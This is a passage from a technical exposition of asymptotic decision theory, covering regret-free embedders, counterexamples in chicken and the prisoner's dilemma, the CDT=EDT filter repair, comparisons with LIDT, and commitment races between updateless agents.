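A researcher who helped invent asymptotic decision theory replied that nobody can build this problem against the original version. The 2016 theorem is about a limiting agent that may not be computable, so Omega may have no program to run. Writing a specific softness setting, such as 0.01, into the embedder does not fix this. The embedder stays fixed in the theorem while the agent's setting goes to zero, so Omega would still be predicting the agent with setting 0.01 and not the agents with smaller settings. Diffractor accepted this argument.

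The 2016 agents also had a perfect private source of randomness. Suppose Omega knows only that its target takes the shiny box with probability 50.5%, and places the money by a separate draw with the same odds. The target then finds the money nearly half the time and averages 505 dollars, exactly what either constant strategy would average. An Omega that can't see the target's random draw could still punish randomising agents by using ten boxes, as in drnickbone's second problem.

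Given this reply, the counterexample no longer refutes the theorem, though the matching game still does. The reply is little help to an agent that someone might build, because any actual program runs at a definite setting and an embedder can contain that program.

### Regret-free embedders

Since the first definition of fairness lets the shiny-box problem through, Diffractor proposed a stricter one. An embedder E is "regret-free" if:

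```
for every embedder F:

lim inf (t → ∞)  ( Exp_t[ E_t(am_t(E)) ]  −  Exp_t[ E_t(am_t(F)) ] )   ≥   0
```

The first expectation is what the argmax agent earns in E when it optimises for E. The second is what it would earn in E if it optimised for some other embedder F. The limit inferior is the lowest level to which the difference keeps returning. If that level is zero or above for every F, the agent would not earn more in the long run by mistaking E for another world.

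In the shiny-box problem, an agent optimising for E would do better by optimising for a different embedder. Let F be an embedder that pays 1 for the blank box and nothing for the shiny one. An agent optimising for F always takes the blank box, which earns 505 dollars in E, while an agent optimising for E earns 5.05 dollars. Optimising for E earns about 500 dollars less, so E isn't regret-free. The agent optimising for F does better because Omega is predicting an agent that optimises for E, and the two agents act differently.

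Now suppose that Omega predicts whoever is choosing. The action goes into both places, the choice and the prediction, and the embedder becomes:

```
E_t(shiny) = 10
E_t(blank) = 0
```

This version is regret-free. The argmax agent takes the shiny box and gets 10 dollars, and optimising for another embedder could not earn it more. Agents that use CDT or any other theory also get either 10 dollars or nothing, so no theory has an advantage. Diffractor concluded that decision theories should be judged on this version. But it differs from the problem in which Omega runs one fixed program, where an agent that acts differently from that program does get 1,000 dollars.

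The new definition also nearly guarantees that, for a regret-free embedder E, the argmax agent expects to do at least as well in the long run as any strategy on its list. For each strategy on the list, there is an embedder F that rewards exactly that strategy's action on every round. The argmax agent for F copies that strategy, and the definition already requires the argmax agent for E to expect at least as much in the long run. The failed 2016 theorem tried to prove a similar result for all fair problems.

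Diffractor had a different reason for considering the definition inadequate for general use. The definition covers only the argmax agent, so an embedder that systematically punishes some other procedure can still count as regret-free. One could replace the argmax agent in the formula with whichever agent is under test, but simple agents would then make ordinary problems look unfair. For example, a badly written program might always pick the action with the lowest payoff in the embedder it is given. In five-and-ten it takes the five. If it were given an embedder with the two values swapped, it would take the ten and earn more, so five-and-ten would count as unfair relative to this program.

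### Conjecture 1

The regret-free condition was meant to support a guarantee for ADT as a whole, which has to choose its embedder. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* states it as a conjecture:

```
If every embedder on the list is regret-free, then
for every embedder E on the list with  lim inf (t → ∞) R_t(E) > 0,
ADT dominates am(E) on E.
```

R_t(E) is the value of the reality filter. In words, ADT should learn to do as well as the argmax agent does in any embedder that observed payoffs don't rule out.

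Requiring embedders to be regret-free doesn't rule out every troublesome one. In agent simulates predictor, the embedder that makes ADT take both boxes on some rounds is regret-free, because taking both boxes always yields more under that embedder. The correct embedder is regret-free too. If the rough calculation for that game is right, ADT's loss in it contradicts the conjecture.

Diffractor's first attempt at a proof used a trader. Suppose the correct embedder E is on the list, but another embedder F keeps taking a clear lead, so that ADT predictably uses F. Say the best payoff is 0.9 in F and 0.8 in E, while both give 0.6 for ADT itself. On each such round, the trader makes four trades:

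| Trade | Price |
|---|---|
| Sell the payoff in F of the argmax agent for F | 0.9 received |
| Buy the payoff in E of the argmax agent for F | at most 0.8 paid |
| Sell the payoff in E of ADT | 0.6 received |
| Buy the payoff in F of ADT | 0.6 paid |

The second price can't stay above 0.8, because E is regret-free. The last two prices agree because both embedders pass the reality filter. The trader therefore collects at least 0.1 at the start. ADT then uses F, which means that it does exactly what the argmax agent for F does. The two payoffs in F are now the same, as are the two in E, so everything the trader bought cancels everything it sold. It keeps the 0.1 and can repeat the trades whenever F leads. No trader can do this forever against a logical inductor, so F can't keep its lead. (The proof also needs the deductive process to reveal promptly which agent ADT copied, because an inductor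 judges traders by their worst possible losses.)

The argument fails when several embedders are nearly tied for the lead. The trader can't tell which one ADT will use, and if ADT doesn't use F, the trades no longer cancel. Making every trade conditional on ADT using F doesn't fix this, because the trader then sells the first payoff at its conditional price, which may be lower than 0.9. The argmax agent for F might expect 0.9 overall but only 0.7 on the rounds when ADT copies it, and at that price the trader has no guaranteed profit. Being regret-free doesn't prevent such a gap. Diffractor tried more elaborate trades, and all failed for the same reason. A month later, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* reported that the game of chicken is a counterexample to the conjecture as stated, and proved a version with stricter filters.

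## Chicken: what happens when an agent meets itself

In 2017, Demski argued that two agents using asymptotic decision theory (ADT) would crash into each other every time they played Chicken. Diffractor disputed this the following year, but then found that the agents would still crash on about one round in nine. This result refuted Conjecture 1, the conjecture that ADT does as well as the argmax agent in any embedder that observed payoffs don't rule out.

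Swerving earns 0.8 whatever the other driver does. Going straight earns 1 if the other driver swerves and 0 otherwise, so its average payoff equals the probability that the other driver swerves. A driver who takes the other's habits as given should go straight when that probability is above 80%. An agent facing an identical agent can't safely reason this way, because the other agent will probably reach the same decision.

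### Three embedders for the same game

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes three embedders for a game between two ADT agents. In all three, the input drives the first car, but the second driver differs.

The copy embedder puts the input in both cars. The spoofer embedder puts an ADT agent in the second car that believes it is facing the input, whichever program that is, and learns to respond to it. The delusion embedder puts an ADT agent there that believes it is facing another ADT agent, even if the first car contains a program that always goes straight.

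In this table, s is the probability that the real agent swerves.

| Embedder | Always swerve | Always go straight | The agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.8 | 0 | real payoff |
| Spoofer | 0.8 | 1 | real payoff |
| Delusion | 0.8 | s | real payoff |

The embedders differ only in how the second driver responds when the agent goes straight. A copy would go straight too, the spoofer's second driver would learn to swerve, and the delusion embedder's second driver would act as it usually does.

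The three embedders agree in the last column because the real game has an ADT agent in each car, and each agent is right about whom it is facing. If the input is an ADT agent, all three embedders describe that game, so playing it can't show which one is correct. Demski kept the name "delusion" from earlier discussions but would have called that embedder the real embedder, and he considered it very debatable which one represents the situation better.

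### Why Demski expected a crash

DDT, the part of ADT that chooses an embedder, picks the most optimistic one that passes the reality filter. All three embedders pass. The spoofer's best payoff is 1, for going straight, and neither of the others has a higher one. ADT therefore uses the spoofer and goes straight, expecting the other driver to swerve. The other driver is also an ADT agent and does the same calculation, so both go straight and get 0.

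According to Demski, SADT acts as if it moved first in games against other SADT agents. Going straight would work against a driver who waited to see what it was facing, but it fails here because neither driver waits.

He considered several explanations. One was that the game doesn't meet the conditions of the theory's optimality theorem, but he thought this uninteresting because it doesn't explain why SADT does badly there. Another was that SADT wrongly assumes it can get any other agent's payoff by copying that agent's strategy. If this were the cause, fixing it would probably make SADT fail in agent simulates predictor, where the same assumption leads it to take one box and get the million.

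Demski eventually blamed the embedder and the reality filter that let it through. The filter tests each embedder on the ADT agent itself, and he proposed testing it instead on the strategy that ADT ends up copying. The spoofer would fail this test, because it returns 1 for "always go straight" but the agent that copies this strategy gets 0. A commenter suggested requiring embedders to pass both tests, but noted that this might not be enough. Demski had not worked out what his stricter test would do, but he suspected that it would turn ADT into something like LIDT.

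### Diffractor's rebuttal

Diffractor argued that ADT would not keep crashing, because the crashes would count as evidence against the spoofer. Suppose that ADT settles on going straight. Its real payoff is then 0 on every round, while the spoofer continues to return 1 for going straight, so the spoofer eventually fails the reality filter. Among the remaining embedders, the copy embedder favours swerving, and so does the delusion embedder, because the other driver now always goes straight. ADT would therefore swerve, which contradicts the assumption.

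Diffractor traced the mistake to the name "ADT", which stood for two different agents. The second driver in the spoofer has only one embedder, the one that describes the driver it is facing. If that driver always goes straight, the second driver learns to swerve. The real opponent chooses among all three embedders, so it won't necessarily respond the same way.

The rebuttal shows that ADT can't go straight forever, but not that the filter keeps the spoofer out. If ADT goes back to swerving, it earns 0.8, which matches the value the spoofer gives for swerving, so the spoofer passes again and gives ADT a reason to go straight. By a rough calculation, this does little harm. If two identical agents both go straight with probability x, they average 0.8(1 − x), while the spoofer's average for the same behaviour is 0.8(1 − x) + x. The gap is x, so the spoofer passes only while x is below the filter's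 tolerance. As the tolerance shrinks, the crashes the spoofer causes become rarer and stop affecting the average.

### Plugging in actions or whole agents

One of the theory's inventors replied that the rebuttal depended on a change Diffractor had made to the theory. Diffractor's embedders take an action as input, but the original ones take a whole agent, and an opponent can respond to the agent itself as well as to its action.

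The inventor first had to restate the game, because no embedder could contain the original theory's limiting agent. In the restated version, both drivers have the same fixed softness setting, which is written into the embedders. In one of these embedders, the opponent knows exactly which agent it is facing. The opponent swerves if the input is a program that can only go straight, but if the input is the ADT agent, the game is the real one and both drivers crash.

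This version of the spoofer passes the reality filter no matter how often the agents crash. Its output for the ADT agent provably equals the agent's real payoff, so the inductor gives both the same expectation. The spoofer still returns 1 for the program that can only go straight, so ADT copies that program and crashes on every round.

When the inputs are agents rather than actions, two drivers that behave identically can still get different responses. The inductor can therefore learn that ADT always goes straight without giving ADT and the straight-only program the same payoff in the embedder. Diffractor had assumed that the two payoffs must match, which is true by definition when the inputs are actions.

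Diffractor then pointed out that this spoofer breaks the original theory's continuity condition, since it returns 0 for ADT and 1 for a program that ADT imitates perfectly. The inventor agreed and concluded that the answer might depend on whether ADT considers discontinuous embedders.

| Version of the theory | What happens to the spoofer |
|---|---|
| Embedders take actions (2018) | It fails the filter if ADT goes straight too often |
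| Embedders take agents and must be continuous (2016) | The continuity condition excludes it |
| Embedders take agents and may be discontinuous | It always passes, and the agents crash |

Demski's argument therefore holds only for the version in the bottom row, which the original optimality theorem didn't cover. The argument still matters for anyone who wants to drop the continuity condition, for instance to model opponents who read each other's code.

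### The crashes that remained

Removing the spoofer doesn't make ADT safe in chicken. Diffractor worked through an example with only the copy and delusion embedders and found a different failure.

The example adds a third action, which consults a random number generator and swerves with probability 90%. If both drivers choose it, each gets a separate draw. For a driver who swerves with probability p, the copy embedder returns:

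```
0.8p + (1 − p)p  =  1.8p − p²
```

The first term is the payoff from swerving, and the second is the payoff from going straight while the copy swerves. The total reaches its maximum of 0.81 at p = 0.9. Randomising is slightly better than always swerving because occasionally one driver goes straight while the other swerves.

The delusion embedder's payoffs depend on s, the probability that the real agent swerves.

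| Embedder | Swerve | Go straight | Swerve 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.8 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Delusion, s = 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Delusion, s = 0.81 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.801 |
| Delusion, s = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose ADT predictably uses the copy embedder. It then swerves on 90% of rounds, so s is 0.9 and the delusion embedder returns 0.9 for going straight. This is more than 0.81, so ADT switches to the delusion embedder.

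Now suppose that it predictably uses the delusion embedder. If s is above 0.8, ADT goes straight and s falls. If s is below 0.8, ADT swerves and s rises. So s approaches 0.8, where every action is worth 0.8 in this embedder. The copy embedder still has 0.81 available, so ADT switches back. (Diffractor's text describes the 80% threshold as the probability of going straight, but the payoffs require it to be the probability of swerving.)

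ADT can't settle on either embedder, and its inductor can't predict which one it will use. This is possible only if the best payoffs in the two embedders are nearly equal, since otherwise the choice would be predictable. The copy embedder's best payoff is fixed at 0.81, so the delusion embedder's must be 0.81 too, which requires s = 0.81. At that value, ADT always goes straight when it uses the delusion embedder and swerves 90% of the time when it uses the copy embedder. To swerve on 81% of rounds, it must therefore use the copy embedder on 90% of them. Diffractor was moderately sure that this is the only stable solution but had no proof.

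The two drivers are identical, so they use the same embedder on the same round:

| Embedder that both drivers use | Share of rounds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90% | 0.81 |
| Delusion | 10% | 0 |
| Both together | 100% | 0.729 |

The agents crash on every round in which they use the delusion embedder and on one in a hundred of the others, for a total of 10.9% of rounds. Two drivers who always swerved would average a payoff of 0.8. ADT does even worse without the random action. The copy embedder's best payoff is then 0.8, so s settles at 0.8, and the agents crash on one round in five and average 0.64.

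The delusion embedder's figure of 0.81 for going straight is accurate as an average over all rounds, because the other driver swerves in 81% of them. But ADT acts on that figure only in the rounds when it uses the delusion embedder, and in those rounds the other driver never swerves. If the two agents chose their embedders independently, each would average about 0.802, so nearly all of the loss comes from choosing the same embedder at the same time.

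Both embedders pass the reality filter, and with each one the argmax agent earns 0.81 while ADT earns 0.729. ADT therefore dominates neither argmax agent, contrary to Conjecture 1. The conjecture requires the embedders to be regret-free, and in September 2018 Diffractor had not yet shown this for one of them. By late October, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* treated the game as a counterexample.

### Two stricter filters

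The repair starts from the difference between two ways of estimating an embedder's worth. The first plugs in the action that looks best according to the embedder. The second plugs in ADT itself and conditions on ADT using that embedder. For the copy embedder, both give 0.81. For the delusion embedder, plugging in "go straight" gives 0.81, but conditioning gives 0, because when ADT uses this embedder, the other driver does too.

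CDT plugs in the action, while evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on it, judging an action by the payoff an agent should expect given that it takes that action. The conditional figure is more accurate here, but using it everywhere would bring back the problem of the rich trader from five-and-ten.

Diffractor's solution was to keep the plugged-in figure and reject embedders for which it strays too far from the conditional one. The repaired agent has two filters. The first is a stricter reality filter, and the second compares the two estimates:

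```
Conditional reality filter for E:

  Σ_F  P_t(F) · | Exp_t[ E_t(me_t) | F ]  −  Exp_t[ U_t | F ] |   <   δ_t

CDT=EDT filter for E:

  P_t(E) · | Exp_t[ E_t(am_t(E)) ]  −  Exp_t[ E_t(me_t) | E ] |   <   δ'_t
```

P_t(F) is the inductor's probability that ADT uses embedder F at round t, and "| F" means "given that ADT uses F". The old reality filter required an embedder to match the real payoff on average. The new one requires it to match on the rounds when ADT uses F, for every F on the list that ADT is at all likely to use. An embedder can no longer pass by giving payoffs that are too high on some rounds and too low on others.

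Multiplying each difference by a probability solves the problem of the rich trader. If ADT almost never uses an embedder, traders can push the conditional figures far from the truth, but the product stays near zero and the embedder still passes. ADT then judges the embedder by the plugged-in figure, which traders can't distort in this way.

In chicken, the conditional reality filter doesn't separate the copy embedder from the delusion embedder, because given ADT as input, both return the real payoff on every round, however one groups the rounds. The CDT=EDT filter does separate them. The copy embedder has no gap. The delusion embedder has a gap of 0.81, and ADT uses it with probability 0.1, so it fails once the tolerance drops below their product, 0.081.

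It doesn't disappear completely. If ADT uses it with some small probability d, the product is about 0.9d, so it passes again when d is below roughly δ'/0.9. It then offers more than the copy embedder, which gives ADT a reason to use it. With a tolerance of δ' = 0.009, this could happen on about one round in a hundred. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, so does the share of crashes from this cause, and the average payoff approaches 0.81.

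### The regret theorem

With both filters in place, Diffractor proved a version of Conjecture 1. If E is on the list and meets four conditions, then:

```
lim sup (t → ∞)   (1/t) · Σ (i = 1 to t) [ E_i(am_i(E)) − U_i ]   ≤   0
```

In the long run, ADT's real average payoff is at least what the argmax agent for E earns in E. The conditions are:

1. The average gap between the payoffs that the inductor expects and the real payoffs goes to zero.
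2. The average gap between what the inductor expects the argmax agent to earn in E and what it does earn there goes to zero.
3. E passes the conditional reality filter.
4. E passes the CDT=EDT filter.

The list no longer requires embedders to be regret-free.

Condition 1 is plausible because the agent learns its payoff soon after each round. Diffractor looked for a trader that could enforce the condition by Kelly betting, which means staking a fraction of one's wealth on each favourable bet. The obstacle is that a logical inductor doesn't give its traders the amount they could lose on the bets they already hold. If it did, the condition would hold automatically.

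Condition 2 restricts the theorem to environments that are "nice" enough to avoid long runs of errors before any correction arrives. Such runs can occur because nobody directly observes what the argmax agent would have earned on rounds when ADT did something else, and computing it may take a very long time.

If the payoffs come from running E on the agent with fresh random bits, the conditional gaps behind condition 3 close, though perhaps too slowly for a given tolerance. Condition 4 has no such guarantee. Diffractor observed that in the known toy games where an embedder fails condition 4, another equally accurate embedder exists in which the agent's choice influences the opponent and the two estimates agree. In chicken, this is the copy embedder, so it counts as the "true" embedder for the theorem, although Demski would have called the other one "real".

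Conditions 1 and 2 let the proof work with the inductor's expectations instead of actual payoffs. The proof then splits ADT's expected payoff according to which embedder it uses. For each embedder F that ADT is reasonably likely to use, it establishes a chain:

```
Exp[ U | F ]  ≈  Exp[ F(ADT) | F ]  ≈  Exp[ F(am(F)) ]  ≥  Exp[ E(am(E)) ]
```

The conditional reality filter gives the first link, and the CDT=EDT filter gives the second. The last link holds because ADT chooses optimistically and would not have used F if E had offered clearly more. So whichever embedder ADT uses, it expects to earn at least about as much as E offers. For the delusion embedder in chicken, the middle link fails because its left side is 0 and its right side is 0.81.

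The chain requires F to pass both filters. If an embedder clearly fails one, its filter value is zero, and ADT will use E instead as long as E offers more than zero. If the inductor gives such an embedder a substantial probability, a trader can bet against it and be certain to win, and this can happen only finitely many times. In the remaining case, E offers almost nothing, so ADT can't do much worse than E.

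Diffractor noticed that the proof uses only part of the conditional reality filter. A single filter that compares F's best payoff with the real payoff on the rounds when ADT uses F would be enough. This is close to the check Demski proposed in 2017. Diffractor preferred to keep both filters because the single filter wouldn't require an embedder to predict correctly what happens when ADT uses a different embedder, and wrong predictions about those rounds are also grounds for rejecting an embedder.

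### Does the repair improve on LIDT?

In reply to the post, Demski said he knew of no example in which the repaired agent does better than LIDT, and he gave a reason to doubt that one exists. The inductor's own conditional expectations can serve as an embedder, which assigns to each action the expected real payoff given that action. This embedder always passes both filters. If another embedder passes them, the payoff it assigns to its recommended action must match the conditional expectation for that action, so its best payoff can't be higher than the best conditional expectation. An optimistic agent therefore has no reason to prefer the other embedder and ends up acting much like LIDT.

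In Chicken, two identical LIDT agents share an inductor, so they explore on the same rounds. When one explores going straight, so does the other, and both learn that it yields 0. They also learn that swerving yields 0.8 and randomising yields 0.81. Apart from its exploration, LIDT reaches the same result as the repaired ADT, and it does not need a list of embedders.

The resemblance extends to LIDT's weaknesses. Demski had shown, in a different formal setting, that CDT and EDT agree if an agent knows the probabilities of its own actions and can randomise without the environment responding to its randomising. LIDT learns its own probabilities, but some environments do respond to its randomising. One example is the troll bridge problem, which Demski described in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). A troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it to explore. An agent that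 starts out avoiding the bridge crosses only when exploring, gets blown up each time, and concludes that crossing is dangerous, even though it would have been safe if it had crossed on purpose.

His other objection was that the argmax agent is a weak benchmark, because it takes both boxes in some versions of Newcomb's problem. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, one embedder leaves the prediction fixed and changes only the action. The two estimates always agree in that embedder, so it passes the CDT=EDT filter, and its argmax agent takes both boxes. The theorem guarantees that ADT will do as well as this agent, which may mean only $1,000 a round.

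The embedder that changes the prediction along with the action does worse under the repair. Suppose ADT takes one box with probability q, and count the million as 1. Substituting "always take one box" gives 1, but the payoff given that ADT uses this embedder is only q, because the predictor has foreseen the mixture. If ADT uses this embedder exactly when it takes one box, the product in the filter is q(1 − q), which is small only when q is close to 0 or 1. But q can't stay close to 1, because the other embedder then gives an extra 1,000 dollars. By this rough calculation, q falls towards 0 and the agent loses nearly the whole million. Demski worried in 2017 that any fix for chicken would make the theory lose its success against the predictor, and he appears to have been right when both embedders are on the list.

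### Committing first

The spoofer embedder amounts to a belief that the other driver will see the agent's choice and adapt to it. Human drivers can try to make that belief true by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. They can then no longer swerve, so a sensible opponent has to.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes what happens when every player understands this. It concerns "consequentialists", agents that choose purely by expected consequences, even when their options are bad because somebody threatened them. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the victim to give way, and will itself give way to a credible threat. Whoever commits first therefore has the advantage, but if two drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

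In chicken, a driver who waits and then swerves if necessary gets 0.8. A driver who commits to going straight gets 1 if the other has not committed, and 0 if the other has. Committing is therefore better on average as long as the other driver commits less than 20% of the time. Two identical drivers who committed on the same 20% of rounds would crash on all of those rounds, which is also the crash rate for ADT without the random action.

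"First" here refers to how much an agent has worked out about the other before it fixes its own behaviour, not to clock time. An agent that learns of the other's commitment while still undecided will adapt to it. This gives each agent a reason to decide before it has thought much, even though all of them would do better if everyone thought longer. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish bullying, but with slightly different definitions of a fair demand. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and they end up in all-out war.

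Updateless agents are especially prone to this because they choose a policy before taking account of what they have observed or worked out. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. In chicken, being updateless is an advantage against an opponent that adapts, because the updateless agent can commit to going straight, or to never yielding to a bully. Two updateless agents have no such advantage over each other, because each has to fix its policy without seeing the other's.

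Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* had tried a moderate version of this early choice. His agent runs its logical inductor for a short time and uses those early prices to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for longer and uses the policy to act on the later prices. In agent simulates predictor, the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to work out the choice, so it can choose to take one box and have the predictor respond. Demski hoped that this would keep ADT's success on that problem without its trouble in games. The early prices serve as an embedder because the inductor has not yet run long enough to settle what the prediction will be.

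Success depends on when the agent chooses its policy. If it chooses too early, its prices may be nonsense, because a logical inductor's first estimates come with almost no guarantees. If it waits too long, it already knows the facts it was supposed to ignore. Demski had no principled way to find a point in between. He also didn't know how two such agents would play against each other, and he expected the result to change a great deal if they chose their policies at different stages. By 2019, he had concluded that the approach did not solve coordination between agents. Choosing whole policies early poses the same problem as choosing actions late, but the agent has more options and less time to consider them.

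An updateless agent that knows it is facing an exact copy can choose the best policy for the pair, because the same policy will govern both cars. In the example above, that policy is to swerve 90% of the time. Agents that are merely similar can't rely on sharing a policy. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) points out that updateless agents with different starting beliefs may choose very different policies and fail to coordinate. They could let their policies depend on what they learn about each other, but each must decide in advance when that is safe, using only its starting beliefs. Soto had found no convincing argument that even most superintelligent agents would start from beliefs compatible enough to avoid the crash.

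## The prisoner's dilemma against a sequence of opponents

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, whereas in chicken the best move depends on what the other driver does. A player in the prisoner's dilemma gets 1 point for defecting and, separately, 3 points if the opponent cooperates, which gives the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0.

So whatever the opponent does, cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 1. As a policy, it does better than defecting only if the opponent is more likely to cooperate with a player who cooperates than with one who defects. Call the difference between these two probabilities the link between the players' moves. A policy of cooperating gains 3 times the link and loses 1, so it does better when the link exceeds one third. The link is 0 for an opponent who ignores the player and 1 for an exact copy. For a mimic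 that matches the player's move with probability q, the link is 2q − 1, which exceeds one third when q exceeds two thirds.

Every decision procedure has to estimate this link or assume it, and that is where the procedures differ.

### Four kinds of opponent

Writing C for cooperating and D for defecting, the embedders for four kinds of opponent are:

```
ignores the player:       E_t(a) = Ind(a_t = D) + 3 · Ind(b_t = C)
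exact copy:               E_t(a) = Ind(a_t = D) + 3 · Ind(a_t = C)
matches a probability:    E_t(a) = Ind(a_t = D) + 3 · P_t(a_t = C)
imitates the player:      E_t(a) = Ind(a_t = D) + 3 · Ind( Q_t(a_t = C) > 1/2 )
```

In the top line, b_t is the opponent's move. The third opponent cooperates with the probability P_t that the player's inductor assigns to the player cooperating, so that line shows an average payoff. The fourth opponent has its own inductor, about as powerful as the player's, and uses it to predict the player's more likely move and make the same one. Q_t is the probability in the opponent's inductor.

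| Opponent | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the player, cooperates on a share r of rounds | 3r | 1 + 3r |
| Exact copy | 3 | 1 |
| Matches a probability | 3 in the limit | 1 in the limit |
| Imitates the player | 3 in the limit | 1 in the limit |

Against the first opponent, always defecting beats every other strategy, including those that change from round to round. A player who knows that the opponent cooperates on even-numbered rounds still has no reason to cooperate.

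Against a copy, always cooperating is best. A player who cooperates with probability p, and whose copy makes its own random draw, has an average payoff of (1 − p) + 3p = 1 + 2p, which is highest at p = 1. The average is the same if the two players share one random draw, whereas sharing a draw made a large difference in matching and chicken.

The third opponent uses the formula from the agent-simulates-predictor problem, with 1 in place of the 1,000 dollars and 3 in place of the million. The fourth differs only in rounding the prediction to a definite move. A program that always makes the same move is easy to predict, so both opponents come to treat it just as a copy would.

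Three of the four embedders therefore give the same result for constant strategies. They give different results when a player departs from their usual move for a single round, because a copy changes its move on that round and the other two opponents don't.

### LIDT against an imitator

LIDT learns about its actions from such rounds. Garrabrant argued that this leads it to defect against the imitator, although steady cooperation would earn it three times as much.

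The reason is the same as in agent simulates predictor. The imitator can't tell on which rounds LIDT will explore, so as long as LIDT usually cooperates, defecting on an exploration round earns 4 instead of 3. LIDT starts to defect regularly, the imitator follows, and the payoff falls to 1. Cooperating on an exploration round then earns 0, so LIDT has no reason to go back to cooperating.

LIDT measured the link correctly for a single unexpected move, where it is 0. For a change of habit, the link is 1.

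The argument requires the imitator to be bad at foreseeing exploration, but not completely unable to foresee it. Suppose the imitator foresees a fraction f of the exploring rounds and matches LIDT's move in those rounds. When LIDT usually cooperates, exploring defection earns 4 − 3f on average, instead of the usual 3. When LIDT usually defects, exploring cooperation earns 3f on average, instead of the usual 1. Both comparisons favour cooperation when f is above one third, so LIDT would learn to cooperate with an imitator that foresees only four in ten exploring rounds.

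An exact copy with the same inductor explores on the same rounds as the original, so f is 1. Two such LIDT agents learn that defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 3, so they cooperate. If the agents have different inductors and explore on unrelated rounds, f is close to 0 and both learn to defect, even if their programs are otherwise the same.

SADT avoids the problem if someone gives it the imitator's embedder, in which "always cooperate" scores 3 and "always defect" scores 1. ADT as a whole is the harder case because it has to choose between embedders.

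### ADT against its own copy

Suppose both players are the same ADT agent, whose list of embedders includes the copy embedder and the delusion embedder. In the 2018 posts, Diffractor worked through a conflict between these two embedders only for chicken. The outcome for the prisoner's dilemma is derived from the published algorithm using the same steps, and is not itself a published result.

Let q be the inductor's probability that the agent cooperates. In the delusion embedder, the opponent cooperates with probability q whatever action the agent considers.

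| Embedder | Cooperate | Defect | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Delusion | 3q | 1 + 3q | 1 + 3q |

Both embedders pass the reality filter, as they do in chicken.

The agent uses whichever embedder offers more. The two offers are equal when 1 + 3q = 3, so q = 2/3. If q stayed above 2/3, the delusion embedder would offer more and the agent would predictably defect, so the inductor would have to lower q. If q stayed below 2/3, the copy embedder would offer more and the agent would predictably cooperate, so the inductor would have to raise q. As a result, q hovers around 2/3, and the inductor can't predict which embedder the agent will use next.

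The two players are identical and switch embedders together:

| Embedder that both players use | Share of rounds | What they do | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 2/3 | Both cooperate | 3 |
| Delusion | 1/3 | Both defect | 1 |
| Both together | | | 7/3, or about 2.33 |

ADT averages 7/3 per round, two thirds of a point less than it would earn from steady cooperation, even though 3 remains available under both embedders. In chicken, most of the loss came from the two drivers using the delusion embedder at the same time, but the timing doesn't matter here. If the players chose their embedders independently, each would still average 1/3 + 3 · 2/3 = 7/3.

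The loss depends only slightly on how much the opponent's cooperation is worth. If it is worth G points instead of 3, the agent hovers at q = 1 − 1/G and loses 1 − 1/G points per round, which is never more than the one point a player gains by defecting. With G = 10, the agent cooperates on 90% of rounds and averages 9.1 points instead of 10.

The spoofer, a third embedder, caused problems in chicken but does not here. Its second player learns to defect against every constant strategy, so it gives a payoff of at most 1, and an optimistic agent prefers the copy embedder.

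This outcome also counts against Conjecture 1, and more simply than the chicken example does, because both embedders are easily seen to be regret-free. An agent that optimises for the copy embedder always cooperates, and one that optimises for the delusion embedder always defects; each does as well as any agent can in its embedder. Both embedders pass the reality filter, yet ADT earns less than the argmax agent for the copy embedder.

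In 2017, Demski remarked in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* that ADT doesn't learn the counterfactual structure one would want when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. He gave no calculation and was writing about the 2016 version of the theory, so he may not have had the derivation above in mind. But the derivation agrees with his remark. The counterfactual one would want is "if I had defected, my copy would have defected too", and on a third of rounds ADT acts on the opposite one.

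Demski's own proposal in that post, average decision theory, avoids the question by taking the right counterfactuals as given. The agent uses a trusted system of axioms to work out what each strategy would have earned on average in the rounds so far, and switches if another strategy leads by more than a set margin. If the axioms imply that a copy makes the same move as the original, the agent cooperates. But someone has to supply those axioms, which is the same task as choosing between the copy and delusion embedders.

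### What the October 2018 filters change

The filters in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* remove nearly all of ADT's loss against its copy. The CDT=EDT filter achieves this by checking the payoff an embedder predicts against what ADT can expect on the rounds when it uses that embedder.

Let d be the share of rounds on which ADT uses the delusion embedder, so that q = 1 − d. The embedder assigns defecting a value of 1 + 3(1 − d). On the rounds when ADT uses it, the opponent also defects, and the actual payoff is 1. The embedder therefore overestimates the payoff by 3(1 − d) on those rounds, and weighting this by d gives a filter value of 3d(1 − d).

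| Share of rounds with the delusion embedder | Filter value | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.667 | 2.33 |
| 1/10 | 0.27 | 2.8 |
| 1/100 | 0.03 | 2.98 |

The original balance, in the top row, no longer holds once the tolerance is below two thirds. The embedder then fails, and it passes again only when ADT uses it so rarely that 3d(1 − d) is below the tolerance. For a small tolerance, d must be at most about a third of the tolerance. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, so does the share of rounds with mutual defection, and the average payoff approaches 3.

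The agent's optimism stops ADT from using the delusion embedder almost always. The filter alone doesn't, because its value is also small when d is close to 1. An agent that almost always defects gets an offer of about 1 from the delusion embedder and 3 from the copy embedder, so it switches to the copy embedder. The copy embedder always passes the filter, because when ADT uses it, both players cooperate and receive the 3 that it offers.

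The repaired agent still learns to defect against the third opponent, the probability-matcher, for the same reason it loses the million in the agent-simulates-predictor problem. LIDT also cooperates with its exact copy and defects against the probability-matcher, so the repaired agent does no better than LIDT in either game.

### Programs that read each other's code

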